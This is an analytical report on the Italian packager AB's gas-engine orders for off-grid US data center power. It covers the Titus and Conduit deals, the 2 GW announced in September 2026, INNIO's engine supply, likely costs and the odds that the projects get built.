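The table compares a gas engine with the two main types of turbine. Efficiencies are calculated from the fuel's lower heating value, as AB and Jenbacher do. The turbine sizes, efficiencies and start times are typical of current models.

| | Large gas turbine | Small gas turbine | Gas engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | 200–450 MW | 5–60 MW | 3.3 MW (Ecomax 33); the largest engines reach about 20 MW |
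| Efficiency | 38–44% alone, 60–64% in a combined-cycle plant | 33–42% | 45.5% (J620, at best) |
| Delivery time | 5–8 years | 1–4 years | 1–4 years |
| Time to full output | 10–30 minutes alone, from half an hour to several hours in a combined-cycle plant | 5–10 minutes for the quicker models | Up to 2.5 minutes (standard J620, already warm) |
| Cost per kW | About $2,400 for a combined-cycle plant (2025) | Very roughly $1,500–2,500 | About $2,000 |

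Power 107's range of one to four years is for smaller machines in general, so an individual order could fall outside it.

The costs are the least certain part of the comparison, because makers rarely publish prices and buyers include different items in their totals. The combined-cycle figure comes from John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, who said in March 2025 that such a plant would cost $2,400 per kW, about three times what his company had paid in 2022. A buyer ordering in 2026 would probably pay more. The engine figure comes from Anthropic's reported purchase of 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators for $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kW. It is only a rough guide to what AB's customers pay, because Caterpillar sells turbines as well as engines and the price may cover more than the machines.

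A large combined-cycle plant is the best of these for a customer who can wait, mainly because it uses less fuel. At 62% efficiency, it burns about 1.6 kWh of gas for each kWh of electricity. A J620 at 45.5% burns 2.2 kWh, or 36% more, which fits Power 107's estimate that smaller machines burn 30% to 50% more gas. But a small turbine running by itself at 38% efficiency would burn about 20% more gas than the J620.

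Because engines are small, a developer in a hurry can also open a data center in stages, with AB delivering enough units for the first building while the factory works on the rest. Engines start quickly too. But an engine plant has far more machines to maintain than a turbine plant. Before counting spares, 2 GW takes about 600 Ecomax 33 units or as few as five of the largest turbines.

### Waiting for the grid or building now

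The grid's biggest advantage is shared reserves. In the earlier example of a 200 MW data center with 250 MW of engines, the spare 50 MW would cost $100 million at $2,000 per kW. A grid spreads the cost of its reserves over millions of customers, who rarely all reach peak demand at once, and its power stations rarely all fail together.

Grid customers can also use whichever source is cheapest at a given hour. Texas has a lot of wind and solar power, and prices often fall when the wind is strong or the sun is out. An isolated gas plant burns gas in those hours too, unless its owner builds wind or solar farms nearby. The plant may also depend on a single pipeline.

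The argument for speed is that electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Industry estimates put the cost of a 1 GW AI data center, including its chips, at roughly $50 billion. Generators for it, with the same 25% spare capacity, would cost about $2.5 billion, or 5% as much. Leaving finished buildings and rapidly aging chips without power for a year could easily cost more than the generators.

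BloombergNEF estimates that the Texas pause would cost $15 billion, or about $300 per kW of the 49.8 GW of delayed demand. That's much less than the price of an engine per kW, so it would make little sense to buy engines just to avoid a pause of a few months. But if costs grew in proportion to the delay, a wait of several years could cost more than the engines.

This reasoning assumes that the data center has customers and could open on time if it had power. A speculative project with no tenant gains little from getting power quickly, and its owner could end up with hundreds of engines and no buyer for their electricity.

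Developers can also start without a grid connection and join the grid later, as GW Ranch and Kilby will. Joulent has already bought the equipment for this and expects to supply spare power to the grid. How well on-site power works as a bridge depends on when the connection arrives. An owner who is connected after two years has paid a lot for a short bridge, while one who waits ten years needs a plant that can run continuously for that long.

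### Do on-site generators protect other customers' bills?

Boland argues that Kilby will shield ordinary customers from the cost of Microsoft's power. The argument is strongest for a plant in island mode, because utilities don't have to build lines or power stations for a data center that draws nothing from the grid. Other customers then can't end up paying for them if the data center closes early. New engines also leave existing power stations available to everyone else, which SB 6 tries to ensure by limiting deals with older plants.

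Other customers can still pay indirectly if the generators push up the price of gas. Gas plants often set the price of electricity in Texas, so more expensive gas would raise bills even for people whose grid never serves a data center. Boland considers this unlikely in west Texas, where the Permian Basin produces more than 25 billion cubic feet of gas a day and a shortage of pipelines keeps local prices low. He is probably right about Kilby, which would use about 2% of that gas.

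The combined effect of all such projects on gas prices is less clear than the effect of a single one. Power 107 reported plans for about 40 GW of off-grid gas plants in Texas. If developers built all of them and ran them at full output with the efficiency of AB's engines, the plants would burn nearly 8 billion cubic feet of gas a day, equal to almost a third of Permian production. Developers will surely build less than that, and some plants will be more efficient, but together they could still affect gas prices significantly, even if no single project does.

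Competition for equipment is another indirect cost. When a data center buys a turbine, a utility may have to wait longer for one or pay more and pass the cost on to its customers. Using gas engines instead leaves more turbines for utilities, but engine plants still need transformers and switchgear, which are also scarce.

Data centers that use both their own engines and the grid can shift transmission costs to other customers. Texas has traditionally divided much of these costs among customers according to how much power they draw during the peak 15 minutes of each of the four summer months. A data center that runs its engines at those moments can avoid much of the charge while relying on the same lines for the rest of the year. The PUCT has begun changing how data centers pay for infrastructure, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions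 Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). The outcome will largely decide whether on-site generation at grid-connected sites saves money for everyone or mainly for the data center.

A data center that stays off the grid also doesn't help pay for existing power lines. When those lines have spare capacity, a new customer that pays its full share can lower everyone else's bills. Where the grid is already full, as in parts of Texas, a data center would need expensive new lines, and other customers are probably better off if it brings its own engines.

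## AB's data center orders from September 2025 to September 2026

Before September 2026, AB had two publicly known data center customers in the United States, the power developers Conduit Power and Titus Low Carbon Ventures. The Conduit partnership, announced in July 2025, came first. AB set aside engines and assembly capacity for Conduit under what Conduit called a "multi-year availability contract". This gave Conduit a place in AB's production schedule, but Conduit still had to order the machines. The companies didn't publish how many engines AB had set aside or what Conduit would owe if it never used them.

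Conduit launched in 2022 with backing from the private equity firm Grey Rock and began by generating power from gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. Its chief executive, Matt Herpich, told Utility Dive that by September 2025 it had about 20 gas and battery installations running or under development in the West Texas oil fields, each of around 10 MW. Data centers were a new market for the company.

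AB and Conduit designed a standard 50 MW block of engines and batteries for data centers, and customers that need more power can add blocks. Each Ecomax 33 engine produces about 3.33 MW, so one block needs 15 engines. Conduit advertised power within 18 months, compared with a wait of five years or more for a new grid connection.

### The Titus agreement

AB's largest publicly known data center deal before September 2026 was with Titus. On 11 September 2025 the companies announced a supply agreement for 673 MW of gas engines, enough for the first phase of several data center parks that Titus was planning in Texas. AB was to deliver up to 202 Ecomax 33 units. Titus Low Carbon Ventures set out this schedule:

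- The first parts of the data center campuses would get power from mid-2027.
- By the fourth quarter of 2027, 400 MW would be in service, or about 120 units.
- The other 273 MW, about 82 units, would follow by mid-2028.

Titus designed the plants to run in island mode with batteries, but it also planned solar farms, wind farms and a high-voltage grid connection at the parks. The connection would let Titus sell electricity to the grid when prices were high enough.

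The deal may not be a firm commitment to the full 673 MW. It covers "up to 202" units, and 673 MW is the maximum, which all 202 would produce together. Titus was still talking to potential tenants for its sites, and an investment bank, PEI Global Partners, was helping it raise capital. Titus expected to time later batches of engines to match tenants' commitments, but it didn't say whether the first 673 MW also depended on finding tenants.

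However, Titus called the 673 MW an "order" and gave dates for all of it, which a developer with only a loose option would be less likely to do. A supply agreement can be binding for some units and optional for others, and neither the split here nor the price is public.

Titus's portfolio came to 7.8 GW, and the two companies planned further batches of engines for more campuses after the first phase, with "multi-gigawatt" growth over time. So even in 2025, AB had an obvious way to reach 2 GW of American orders if Titus found the tenants.

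### The Conduit purchase

Conduit's order for 75 Ecomax 33 units, totaling 250 MW, was smaller but more clearly binding, because Conduit had already executed the purchase orders when it announced them in November 2025. The order equals five of the 50 MW blocks. Conduit's earlier orders, which brought its total to about 300 MW, were probably for around 15 units, or one more block.

Conduit Power intended all 300 MW for data centers under development in Texas and Wyoming, and Herpich spoke of "off-grid deployments" in 2027. Every new unit would have batteries beside it. Conduit also specified units that could work in changeable temperatures and at high altitude. Altitude matters in Wyoming, much of which is more than 1,500 meters above sea level.

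Conduit didn't name the data centers. One plausible user is Prometheus Hyperscale, a data center developer that had announced a partnership with Conduit two months earlier. Prometheus was building at least two data centers in Texas beside batteries owned by the energy company ENGIE, and the partners said Conduit's plants could eventually reach 300 MW at each site. Prometheus was also developing a 1.2 GW campus in Wyoming. These projects are in the two states named in Conduit's announcement, but neither company has publicly said that the 75 units are for them.

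If Prometheus is the user, the engines may not stay where Conduit first installs them. Herpich told Utility Dive that Conduit could supply the Texas sites for an initial five years, after which the engines could serve as backup or move to another site, though he stressed that this timeline was "not set in stone". He also said that most large cloud companies prefer on-site power combined with a grid connection, because an isolated plant as reliable as the grid costs far more than they want to pay. These projects may therefore start off-grid and connect to the grid later.

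AB and Conduit gave different totals. AB wrote that Conduit was developing "additional projects for a total capacity of 350 MW by 2027", but in a quote in the same release, Herpich gave 300 MW, as Conduit did. AB may have included projects for which Conduit had not yet bought engines, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. AB also expected Conduit to expand further in late 2027 and 2028.

AB's president, Angelo Baronchelli, told Deganello that Conduit's order was the first of its size, but AB had already announced an agreement with Titus for nearly three times as much. The simplest explanation is that in November 2025 Baronchelli didn't yet regard the Titus agreement as an order. He may also have been speaking loosely. In AB's release, he said the Conduit order "adds to others already acquired in the sector", which could include Titus.

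### The March 2026 total

AB first gave a combined figure on 11 March 2026, when it opened its new American headquarters near Houston. AB wrote that its American subsidiary had recently secured projects "in the league of 1 GW", all using Jenbacher engines. It didn't list the customers.

The known deals add up to almost exactly that amount:

673 MW (Titus) + 300 MW (Conduit) = 973 MW

With AB's figure of 350 MW for Conduit, the total would be 1,023 MW. Either number fits, so the disagreement over Conduit's figure doesn't matter here.

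The match is good evidence that the March figure was a running total, but AB could have reached 1 GW in other ways. AB said the projects covered "power generation" as well as data centers, so some of the capacity may be for plants that sell electricity to the grid. In December 2025, for example, Conduit Power announced 200 MW of new gas plants in West Texas that would sell their output in the ERCOT market. Conduit didn't name an engine supplier, but AB is a likely one because the July partnership made it the main supplier for Conduit's projects and covered grid plants too. Adding those 200 MW would bring the total to about 1.17 GW, which could still count as "in the league of 1 GW".

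Without Titus, AB would have needed about 500 MW from unannounced customers to reach 1 GW, because Conduit's data center engines and grid plants together come to only about 500 MW. AB therefore probably counted the Titus agreement as "secured" by March. Either Titus had made a firmer commitment over the winter, or AB calls agreements "secured" even when customers haven't fully committed to them. The second possibility is a reason for caution about the September announcement, which also used the word.

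### The announcement of 28 September 2026

The table sets AB's announcement of 2 GW for five projects, as Enerdata summarized it, beside AB's earlier deals and its March statement.

| | Titus | Conduit | AB's March statement | AB's September announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 September 2025 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| Capacity | 673 MW | 250 MW, or about 300 MW with earlier orders | Roughly 1 GW | About 2 GW |
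| Equipment | Up to 202 Ecomax 33 units | 75 Ecomax 33 units | Jenbacher engines, number not given | Ecomax units with Jenbacher engines, number and size not given |
| Location | Texas | Texas and Wyoming | Not given | Texas and Oklahoma |
| Customer | Titus, with tenants under discussion | Conduit, with data centers not named | Not given | Not given |
| Schedule | 400 MW by the fourth quarter of 2027, the rest by mid-2028 | 2027 | Not given | Not given |
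| Commitment | Supply agreement | Executed purchase orders | "Secured" | "Secured" |

The September column has the largest capacity and some of the fewest details. Enerdata's summary leaves out several facts that a reader would need in order to judge the projects:

- The customers. A large cloud company with its own money is a much safer buyer than a developer still looking for tenants.
- The sites, and how AB's engines are divided between the two states. Four of the five projects could be in Texas, or only one.
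- The delivery dates. Titus allowed about 21 months between announcing its agreement and first power. If the five projects take as long, their first engines will start around the middle of 2028.
- The number and model of the engines.
- The type of contract, including how much a customer would have to pay to cancel.
- The price, and whether it includes batteries, maintenance or installation.
- Whether the data centers will also have grid connections.

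A short summary naturally omits details, so their absence from it doesn't prove that AB is withholding them.

In March AB wrote that it had secured *projects*, which clearly means business from customers. In September it wrote that it had secured *capacity for* projects, which could mean the same thing or that AB had reserved 2 GW of engines from INNIO to supply them. AB made a similar promise to Conduit in 2025, when it set engines aside before Conduit had ordered them all. The more natural reading is still that customers have chosen AB, because suppliers rarely announce that they have reserved parts.

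### Candidates for the Oklahoma project

The Oklahoma project should be easier to identify than the ones in Texas, because few data centers in Oklahoma plan to generate their own power. A 2025 state law made self-supply easier, but Bennett-Steele reported in August 2026, in *Some data centers are building their own power plants*, that most of the data centers announced in Oklahoma intend to work with local utilities.

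One exception became public eight days after AB's announcement. Scale Datacenters, which launched about two years earlier, is investing in an off-grid power plant for its Oklahoma City campus, according to *Oklahoma City data center campus invests in off-grid power plant* (Bennett-Steele, 2026). The company is reusing buildings that belonged to the gas producer Chesapeake Energy.

No public evidence shows that Scale is AB's customer, although the timing and the state fit. AB's five projects average 400 MW, or about 120 engines each, which would be a lot to fit on a former office campus in a city. But AB hasn't said that the projects are equal in size, so one of them could be much smaller. Scale could also have bought from any of AB's many competitors.

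### Does the 2 GW include the earlier orders?

AB had secured roughly 1 GW of orders by March and announced about 2 GW in September. The September figure could include all of the earlier orders, in which case AB added about 1 GW in six months. It could also be entirely new business, which would bring AB's total to about 3 GW, or the five projects could include only some of the earlier orders.

The table shows what each possibility would mean, assuming that the March total consisted of the Titus and Conduit deals and that every unit is an Ecomax 33. The middle row covers the case where the 2 GW includes Titus's engines but not Conduit's.

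| What the 2 GW contains | Added since March | AB's total | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titus, Conduit and new orders | About 1 GW | About 2 GW | About 600 |
| Titus and new orders | About 1.3 GW | About 2.3 GW | About 690 |
| Only new orders | About 2 GW | About 3 GW | About 890 |

The best argument that the 2 GW is a running total is that AB seems to have announced one in March, when it combined deals from the previous autumn into one round number. The 2 GW looks like the next milestone in that series. A running total would also imply a smaller jump in sales. In November 2025, AB described Conduit's 250 MW as "one of the most important orders" it had ever won in North America. Two gigawatts of new business would be eight times as much, less than a year later.

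The locations are a problem for interpreting the 2 GW as a complete running total. Conduit bought its engines for Texas and Wyoming, but AB mentioned only Texas and Oklahoma. Conduit might have moved all its engines to Texas, which would be fairly easy because they are in containers. AB might also have left out Wyoming because it was counting only some of its projects, but then the 2 GW would not be a complete total.

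Oklahoma doesn't fit the earlier deals either. Conduit never mentioned it, and Titus described its portfolio as covering ERCOT and two other grid regions, MISO and SERC, which lie mostly in the Midwest and the Southeast. Most of Oklahoma is in a fourth region, SPP. So at least one of the five projects is probably new.

The number of projects also makes it less likely that the 2 GW is a full running total. Titus wrote of several Texas "projects" and "sites", so its first phase presumably covers at least two of the five. Conduit's engines would go to at least one more. That leaves no more than two projects, including the one in Oklahoma, for the remaining 1 GW, so they would have to average at least 500 MW. That is twice the size of Conduit's whole November order, and AB would have had good reason to announce projects that large separately, although data centers of that size exist and the VoltaGrid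 plant for Stargate Frontier will be much bigger.

Entirely new business would explain the locations with no extra assumptions. It would also fit the plans of AB's customers Titus and Conduit, which both expected to buy more engines. Baronchelli had told Deganello that AB had "a pipeline of a few thousand MW" for the next five years. A pipeline includes possible sales as well as signed ones, so AB was pursuing enough business to reach 3 GW but had not necessarily won it.

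A partial overlap is also plausible, most obviously with the Titus engines. These are Ecomax units for on-site power at data centers in Texas, which matches AB's description in September. If Titus found tenants and turned its supply agreement into a firm order during 2026, AB might well have announced the same 673 MW again as part of a larger deal.

The Wyoming and Oklahoma details make a complete running total the least likely of the three possibilities, but it is unclear which of the other two is correct. In all three cases, AB added between 1 and 2 GW after March, unless earlier customers cancelled orders and AB replaced them. Adding the March and September figures to get 3 GW would be a mistake without confirmation that no engines are counted in both.

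### How many engines

The estimate of about 600 units for the new projects assumes 3.33 MW per unit, the size of Conduit's units. Titus's 202 units total 673 MW, which gives the same average. AB's 2 GW figure is approximate, and if the true capacity is between 1.9 and 2.1 GW, the projects would need about 570 to 630 units.

The choice of engine could make a bigger difference. AB builds Ecomax units in many sizes. It would need only about 445 units with Jenbacher's 24-cylinder J624, which produces about 4.5 MW, or about 740 with the 16-cylinder J616, which produces about 2.7 MW. The Ecomax 33 is the best guess because both Titus and Conduit chose it, and AB can build a large batch more easily if the units are all alike.

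The estimate also assumes that the 2 GW is nameplate capacity. If it is firm capacity, the projects would need about 750 units, assuming the same 25% margin as the earlier hypothetical plant.

### What the equipment might cost

The only publicly known price for one of AB's big American orders is Conduit's. Deganello reported that it was worth more than €200 million, which gives a minimum price per megawatt:

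€200 million ÷ 250 MW = €0.8 million per MW

That is about €2.7 million for each of the 75 units. At the same price, the 2 GW would cost:

2,000 MW × €0.8 million per MW = €1.6 billion

This is about $1.9 billion at the exchange rate of November 2025, when a euro was worth around $1.16.

The estimate could be too low or too high. If "more than €200 million" meant €240 million, the estimate would rise to about €1.9 billion. But Conduit's contract also included maintenance. If that made up a fifth of a €200 million contract, the machines alone would cost €0.64 million per MW, or about €1.3 billion for 2 GW. Deganello didn't report how many years of maintenance the contract covered.

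Prices may also have changed between the two announcements. A buyer of 600 units can usually negotiate a lower price per unit than a buyer of 75, but AB could charge more in 2026 if customers were competing for scarce engines. Tariffs add to the uncertainty because AB builds the units in Italy. Baronchelli acknowledged that American tariffs affected the business, though AB still won Conduit's order in an international tender.

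Conduit's later financing offers a rough check on AB's price for the data center units, which works out at about $0.93 million per MW. In April 2026 Conduit Power (2026) announced a $200 million equipment leasing facility from the investment firm Eldridge for its 200 MW of grid plants, or $1 million per MW. The two figures are close but may not be comparable, because the lease might not cover all the equipment and Conduit still hadn't named the supplier.

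Both figures are about half of the $2 million per MW that Anthropic reportedly paid for its Caterpillar generators. At Anthropic's price, 2 GW would cost $4 billion. Part of the gap may come from what each price includes. AB's customers must also pay for land, foundations, gas pipes, transformers and the cables to the data center, and possibly for batteries. Anthropic also took over another company's orders in a tight market, and it may have paid extra to get the machines sooner.

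So €1.6 billion is best understood as a rough price for AB's units and some years of service, not for five finished power plants. AB would have to spend part of it on engines from INNIO. The total would still be more than three times the €500 million in revenue that the whole company was aiming for in 2025.

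## Whether the engines will be delivered and the projects built

AB has never built gas-engine units at the pace these projects need. At its earlier rate of a little over 100 MW a year, 2 GW would take about 19 years.

Counting megawatts overstates the problem because AB's older units were small. They averaged about 1.2 MW, so 100 MW a year was roughly 90 units. An Ecomax 33 takes more work to build than a 1.2 MW unit, but probably not three times as much, because each has one engine, one enclosure and one control system. Counted by unit, the new projects need about seven years of AB's earlier production, or roughly 600 units.

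The earlier American deals already require AB to speed up. Titus wanted about 120 units in service by the end of 2027, and Conduit's 300 MW, also for 2027, would take about 90 more. That is about 210 units in a little over two years, on top of AB's usual business. If the 2 GW is all new and AB delivers it over three years, it will have to build another 200 units a year, or about four a week.

AB can probably expand assembly more easily than it can get the engines, since a packager can add shifts and welding lines or pay other companies to make the enclosures. Mesa Power Solutions (2026), an American generator company, opened a $70 million campus in Wyoming in August and raised its output of natural gas generators to 2 GW a year. Mesa's generators may be simpler than AB's, but its investment is small compared with the roughly €1.6 billion AB might charge for 2 GW.

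### How many engines INNIO can make

INNIO could produce 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 and aims to reach about 10 GW a year by 2030. On its first earnings call, in July 2026, INNIO (2026) described a two-stage expansion. The first stage should raise capacity to about 7 GW a year, mainly through a new assembly line in Jenbach, Austria, and more machining in nearby Hall. The second relies on its factory in Waukesha, Wisconsin, where it plans to increase production starting in 2028. INNIO is also expanding in Welland, Ontario, and setting up sites in New Jersey and Texas to put engines into containers.

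The location of the second stage could matter to AB. Engines from Jenbach have a short trip to AB's Italian factory, but engines from Wisconsin would have to cross the Atlantic twice unless AB assembled them in the United States.

So far the expansion seems to be going well. In the second quarter of 2026 INNIO delivered 1.3 times as many gigawatts as a year earlier. Its data center equipment revenue was $463 million in the third quarter, up from $38 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *INNIO Q3 2026* (2026). INNIO's chief financial officer, Dennis Schulze, told analysts that the company holds back some future production slots until it is confident the new capacity will be ready on time. This makes it less likely that INNIO has promised engines it cannot build. Its suppliers still have to keep up, and INNIO's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists supply chain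 disruptions and tariffs among the company's risks.

### Who has already claimed them

At the end of June 2026, INNIO had more than 15 GW of orders and reserved production slots, over four times what it had delivered in the previous 12 months. Building that much would take more than four years at the 2025 rate, or a little over two years at 7 GW a year. About 64% of the orders and reservations, or 9.6 GW, were for on-site power at data centers. If that 9.6 GW already included all of AB's 2 GW, AB's projects made up about a fifth of it.

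INNIO has sold all its production for 2027. Its chief executive, Olaf Berlien, said it was discussing deliveries in 2029 and 2030 with customers. AB announced its 2 GW two months later. If AB had only just ordered the engines, most would probably arrive in 2029 or later, well after the mid-2028 date that Titus's schedule would suggest.

AB could start sooner if it had already reserved engines, as it did for Conduit in 2025. INNIO has similar arrangements with other resellers. Rehlko, an American generator maker, has a framework agreement for about 1.25 GW over three years, which expands an earlier firm reservation of 700 MW. AB calls itself Jenbacher's largest wholesale customer, so it probably has reservations too. The delivery dates therefore depend partly on how much of the 2 GW comes from the Titus and Conduit engines, which AB had reason to reserve when the wait was shorter.

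INNIO ties each reservation to a single project, does not let the customer trade it, and typically requires a non-refundable down payment. If AB reserved 2 GW on these terms, somebody has made down payments for five specific projects. But INNIO may give a large reseller more freedom, and a customer can always abandon a reservation by giving up the down payment.

VoltaGrid has the largest publicly known claim on INNIO's production. It ordered 2.3 GW in October 2025, and in February 2026 INNIO (2026) announced an agreement to supply another 1.5 GW by 2028. In July INNIO reported a 1.1 GW order from an unnamed data center developer, with deliveries until 2031. The same customer later added 620 MW. In September INNIO (2026) booked a firm order for 450 MW, and 24/7 Wall St. identified the buyer as Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company that has moved into power generation.

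Together with Rehlko's agreement, these orders come to about 7.2 GW, or two years of production at the 2025 rate. In October, INNIO also extended its partnership with Aggreko, a generator rental company, through 2031 (INNIO, 2026).

INNIO is also becoming more of a competitor to AB. Its new packaging site in Waller, Texas, close to AB's American headquarters near Houston, will let it sell more finished units directly to data centers. But INNIO has a reason to leave some of this work to others. Schulze said its early data center products, which included more than the engine, earned lower margins than its main business.

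Orders can also fall through. INNIO's equipment backlog reached $7.96 billion by the end of September 2026, up 142% in a year. Quartr's *INNIO Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) mentions the risks that INNIO depends heavily on some customers and that part of the backlog may never become revenue. If a large customer cancelled, INNIO would lose business but AB might get engines sooner.

### Engine orders from other manufacturers

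The table compares AB's announcement with other large engine deals for data centers.

| Supplier | Capacity | Buyer or project | Announced | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | About 2 GW | Five projects in Texas and Oklahoma | September 2026 | "Secured" |
| Caterpillar | 2 GW | American Intelligence & Power, for a campus in West Virginia | January 2026 | Order |
| INNIO | 1.5 GW | VoltaGrid | February 2026 | Order |
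| Bergen Engines | About 750 MW | Crusoe | 2026 | About 438 MW under contract, 310 MW under a letter of intent |
| ERock | 486 MW | A campus in Texas | December 2026 | Agreement |
| INNIO | 450 MW | Liberty Energy | September 2026 | Firm order |

The ERock deal is the newest. Proctor (2026), in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*, reported that the Houston company would support delivery and installation. Other manufacturers also have large American data center orders, including 790 MW for Wärtsilä of Finland, 480 MW for Everllence of Germany and 275 MW for 2G Energy, a German cogeneration company whose business resembles AB's.

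AB's 2 GW total is among the largest, but its size is not a reason to doubt it. It covers five projects averaging 400 MW each, which is ordinary for this market. Martin Widner, who leads INNIO's data center sales, told analysts that 1.1 GW was now a "common size" for an order.

Delivery times vary a lot. Caterpillar's 2 GW order was for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, much sooner than INNIO could supply a new customer. But Caterpillar's backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026). That total includes construction and mining machines, so it overstates the queue for generators. Still, an AB customer that lost its engines could not count on another maker to replace them quickly.

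Companies may also calculate their headline figures differently. VoltaGrid's 1.5 GW order includes 300 engines of two models, the J620 and the larger J624. Even if all 300 were J624s of about 4.5 MW, they would produce only 1.35 GW, or 10% less than the headline figure. The rest may come from other equipment, or INNIO may have used a higher rating. A 10% difference in AB's 2 GW would be about 200 MW, or 60 Ecomax 33 units.

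### How many proposed gas plants get built

Michael Thomas, founder of the market intelligence platform Cleanview, estimates that about 30% of proposed gas plants in the United States have historically reached commercial operation. He expects only 20% to 25% of current proposals to do so, because many depend on uncertain data center projects.

Thomas was responding to an August 2026 study by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants worldwide. It counted 378 GW of American gas plants in development, double the total six months earlier. About half, 189 GW, was for on-site power at data centers. Only 52 GW was under construction, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*. Jenny Martos, who wrote the study, said it had become "nearly impossible" to tell unrealistic proposals from those with a real chance.

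The 30% rate is probably too low for a project that has already ordered its engines, because it includes proposals that never got beyond an announcement. Two-thirds of the gas capacity in development worldwide doesn't yet have a named turbine or engine manufacturer, so a developer who has chosen a supplier and paid a deposit has gone further than most.

How much further an equipment order raises a project's chance of being built depends on how many failed projects also ordered equipment. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposed plants get built, and that all 30 order their equipment first. If 7 of the 70 that fail (10%) also order equipment, then 30 of the 37 projects with orders get built, or 81%. The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions.

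| Share of failed projects that had ordered equipment | Success rate with an order, if 30% of all proposals succeed | Success rate with an order, if 20% of all proposals succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 71% |
| 30% | 59% | 45% |
| 50% | 46% | 33% |

In the past, the top row was probably the most accurate. Developers could usually get equipment within a year or two, so they had little reason to order it before they had financing and a customer. Now that engines and turbines are scarce, developers try to order them much earlier. Engine No. 1 bought about 4 GW of turbines before it had a customer, and Titus signed with AB while it was still looking for tenants. An order is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and a success rate of 40% to 70% seems more reasonable than 80%.

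This range applies only if AB's customers have made binding commitments. If "secured" means they can still cancel at little cost, the projects may be only slightly more likely to be built than the average proposal.

It is also unlikely that all five will be built. If each project had a 60% chance, and the chances were independent, three would be built on average, with a total of about 1.2 GW if all five were the same size. The chance of all five succeeding would be only 8%:

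0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

Even if each of the five projects had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed would be only about 33% if their outcomes were independent. But the projects share many risks. A fall in demand for AI computing could stop several at once, and continued strong demand would help them all. This makes it more likely that all five succeed, and also that all five fail, than if the projects were independent.

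A project that opens two years late still counts as a success in Thomas's completion rates, but it could be a failure for a tenant that needed the computers in 2028.

### How a missing tenant, loan or pipeline stops a project

A data center developer usually needs a tenant before it can build. Few developers can pay for a large campus with their own money, and lenders want to know who will repay them. A lease of about 15 years with a large technology company provides a predictable income to lend against. Without one, the developer can perhaps buy land and pay deposits, but it will struggle to pay for everything else.

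Suppose one of AB's projects has 400 MW of engines. The AB units would cost about $370 million at the minimum price in Conduit's order. A complete power plant might cost about $800 million at the price per megawatt that Anthropic reportedly paid for its generators. With the same 25% margin for spare engines, the plant could reliably power a 320 MW data center. That data center and its chips would cost about $16 billion, at $50 billion per gigawatt.

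The engines are only around 2% of the total investment, so having them does little to persuade anyone to fund the other 98%. The order also doesn't force the developer to continue. If the developer had paid a 15% deposit, it would lose about $56 million by cancelling, but going ahead without a tenant would mean paying another $314 million for engines with nothing to power.

A signed lease may not be enough to secure a loan if the tenant's finances are weak. An established cloud company can pay rent from its existing profits, while a young AI company may depend on raising money from investors every year. Lenders may ask a weaker tenant for a larger deposit or a guarantee from another company, and may refuse the loan if they don't get one.

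The gas supply can cause similar trouble. A site needs a pipeline connection with enough spare capacity to run all its engines on the coldest days, when other customers also want gas. If there isn't one, a pipeline company has to build a branch line, and it usually first wants a long contract in which the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses the gas. A developer without a tenant will find it hard to sign such a contract, and lenders may hesitate until the gas supply is certain.

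A late pipeline can leave a finished plant idle, because Jenbacher gas engines can't switch to diesel. Trucks can bring in liquefied or compressed natural gas, but this is expensive and hard to sustain for hundreds of megawatts. Gas is plentiful near the Permian Basin, but sites there still need a pipeline.

Construction workers are scarce too. Widner told analysts that companies that design and build power plants in the United States have limited capacity. He sees this as an advantage for containerized engines, which need less work at the site. AB's customers should benefit in the same way, but they still have to find crews to build the data centers.

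Most of these questions are already settled for some projects. Energy Vault (2026), the buyer of 2G's engines, announced in July that it had begun building a campus in Snyder, Texas, for Crusoe's cloud computing business. A project with a known tenant and construction under way is much more likely to be completed than one that has only ordered engines. Some of AB's five projects may be just as advanced, but outsiders can't tell until the tenants are public.

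### OpenAI and the Abilene expansion

A project can lose its tenant even where a data center is already running. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is building a 1.2 GW campus that Oracle rents to provide computing for OpenAI. According to press reports, Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion of about 600 MW that the companies had discussed there. They did so in March 2026, after long negotiations over financing and changes in what OpenAI needed. OpenAI said it chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

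The decision didn't affect the original campus, and it wasn't a sign that OpenAI needed less computing overall. But a tenant's reason for leaving makes little difference to an engine supplier. A 600 MW data center with the same margin for spares would need 750 MW of engines, or about 225 Ecomax 33 units. A developer who had ordered them for OpenAI would have had no customer for their power.

Later that month, Crusoe announced another tenant, Microsoft, for a 900 MW campus in Abilene with its own power plant. So losing a tenant may only delay a good site, or even lead to a larger project. But a new tenant may want a different schedule or a different mix of engines, batteries and grid power.

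Crusoe had advantages that many developers lack. It was already building one of the world's best-known data centers in Abilene, with workers and contractors on site, and large technology companies knew it could deliver. A small developer with an empty field and its first big engine order would probably take much longer to replace a tenant and might run out of money first.

### What happens to the engines if a site fails

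If a customer cancels, the outcome depends first on whether the engines have left the factory. With INNIO's agreement, AB can use the production slot for another project if the customer cancels early enough. The customer can't sell its place in the queue because INNIO bans trading reservations. INNIO says it has more requests than it can fill, so another buyer would probably take the engines in the current market. AB might earn more from that buyer if prices had risen.

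A customer who already owns the units can sell them. Anthropic's purchase from OnePWR shows that a large company will take over generator orders when it needs power quickly. A second buyer saves time but has to accept the equipment as built. Units with American 60 Hz generators, for example, would need changes before they could run in Europe.

The owner can also move the engines to another of its sites. Conduit has discussed doing this after an initial period of about five years. Even with containerized units, the owner has to disconnect and transport each one, pay for new foundations, cables and gas pipes, and get permission to run the engines at the new location.

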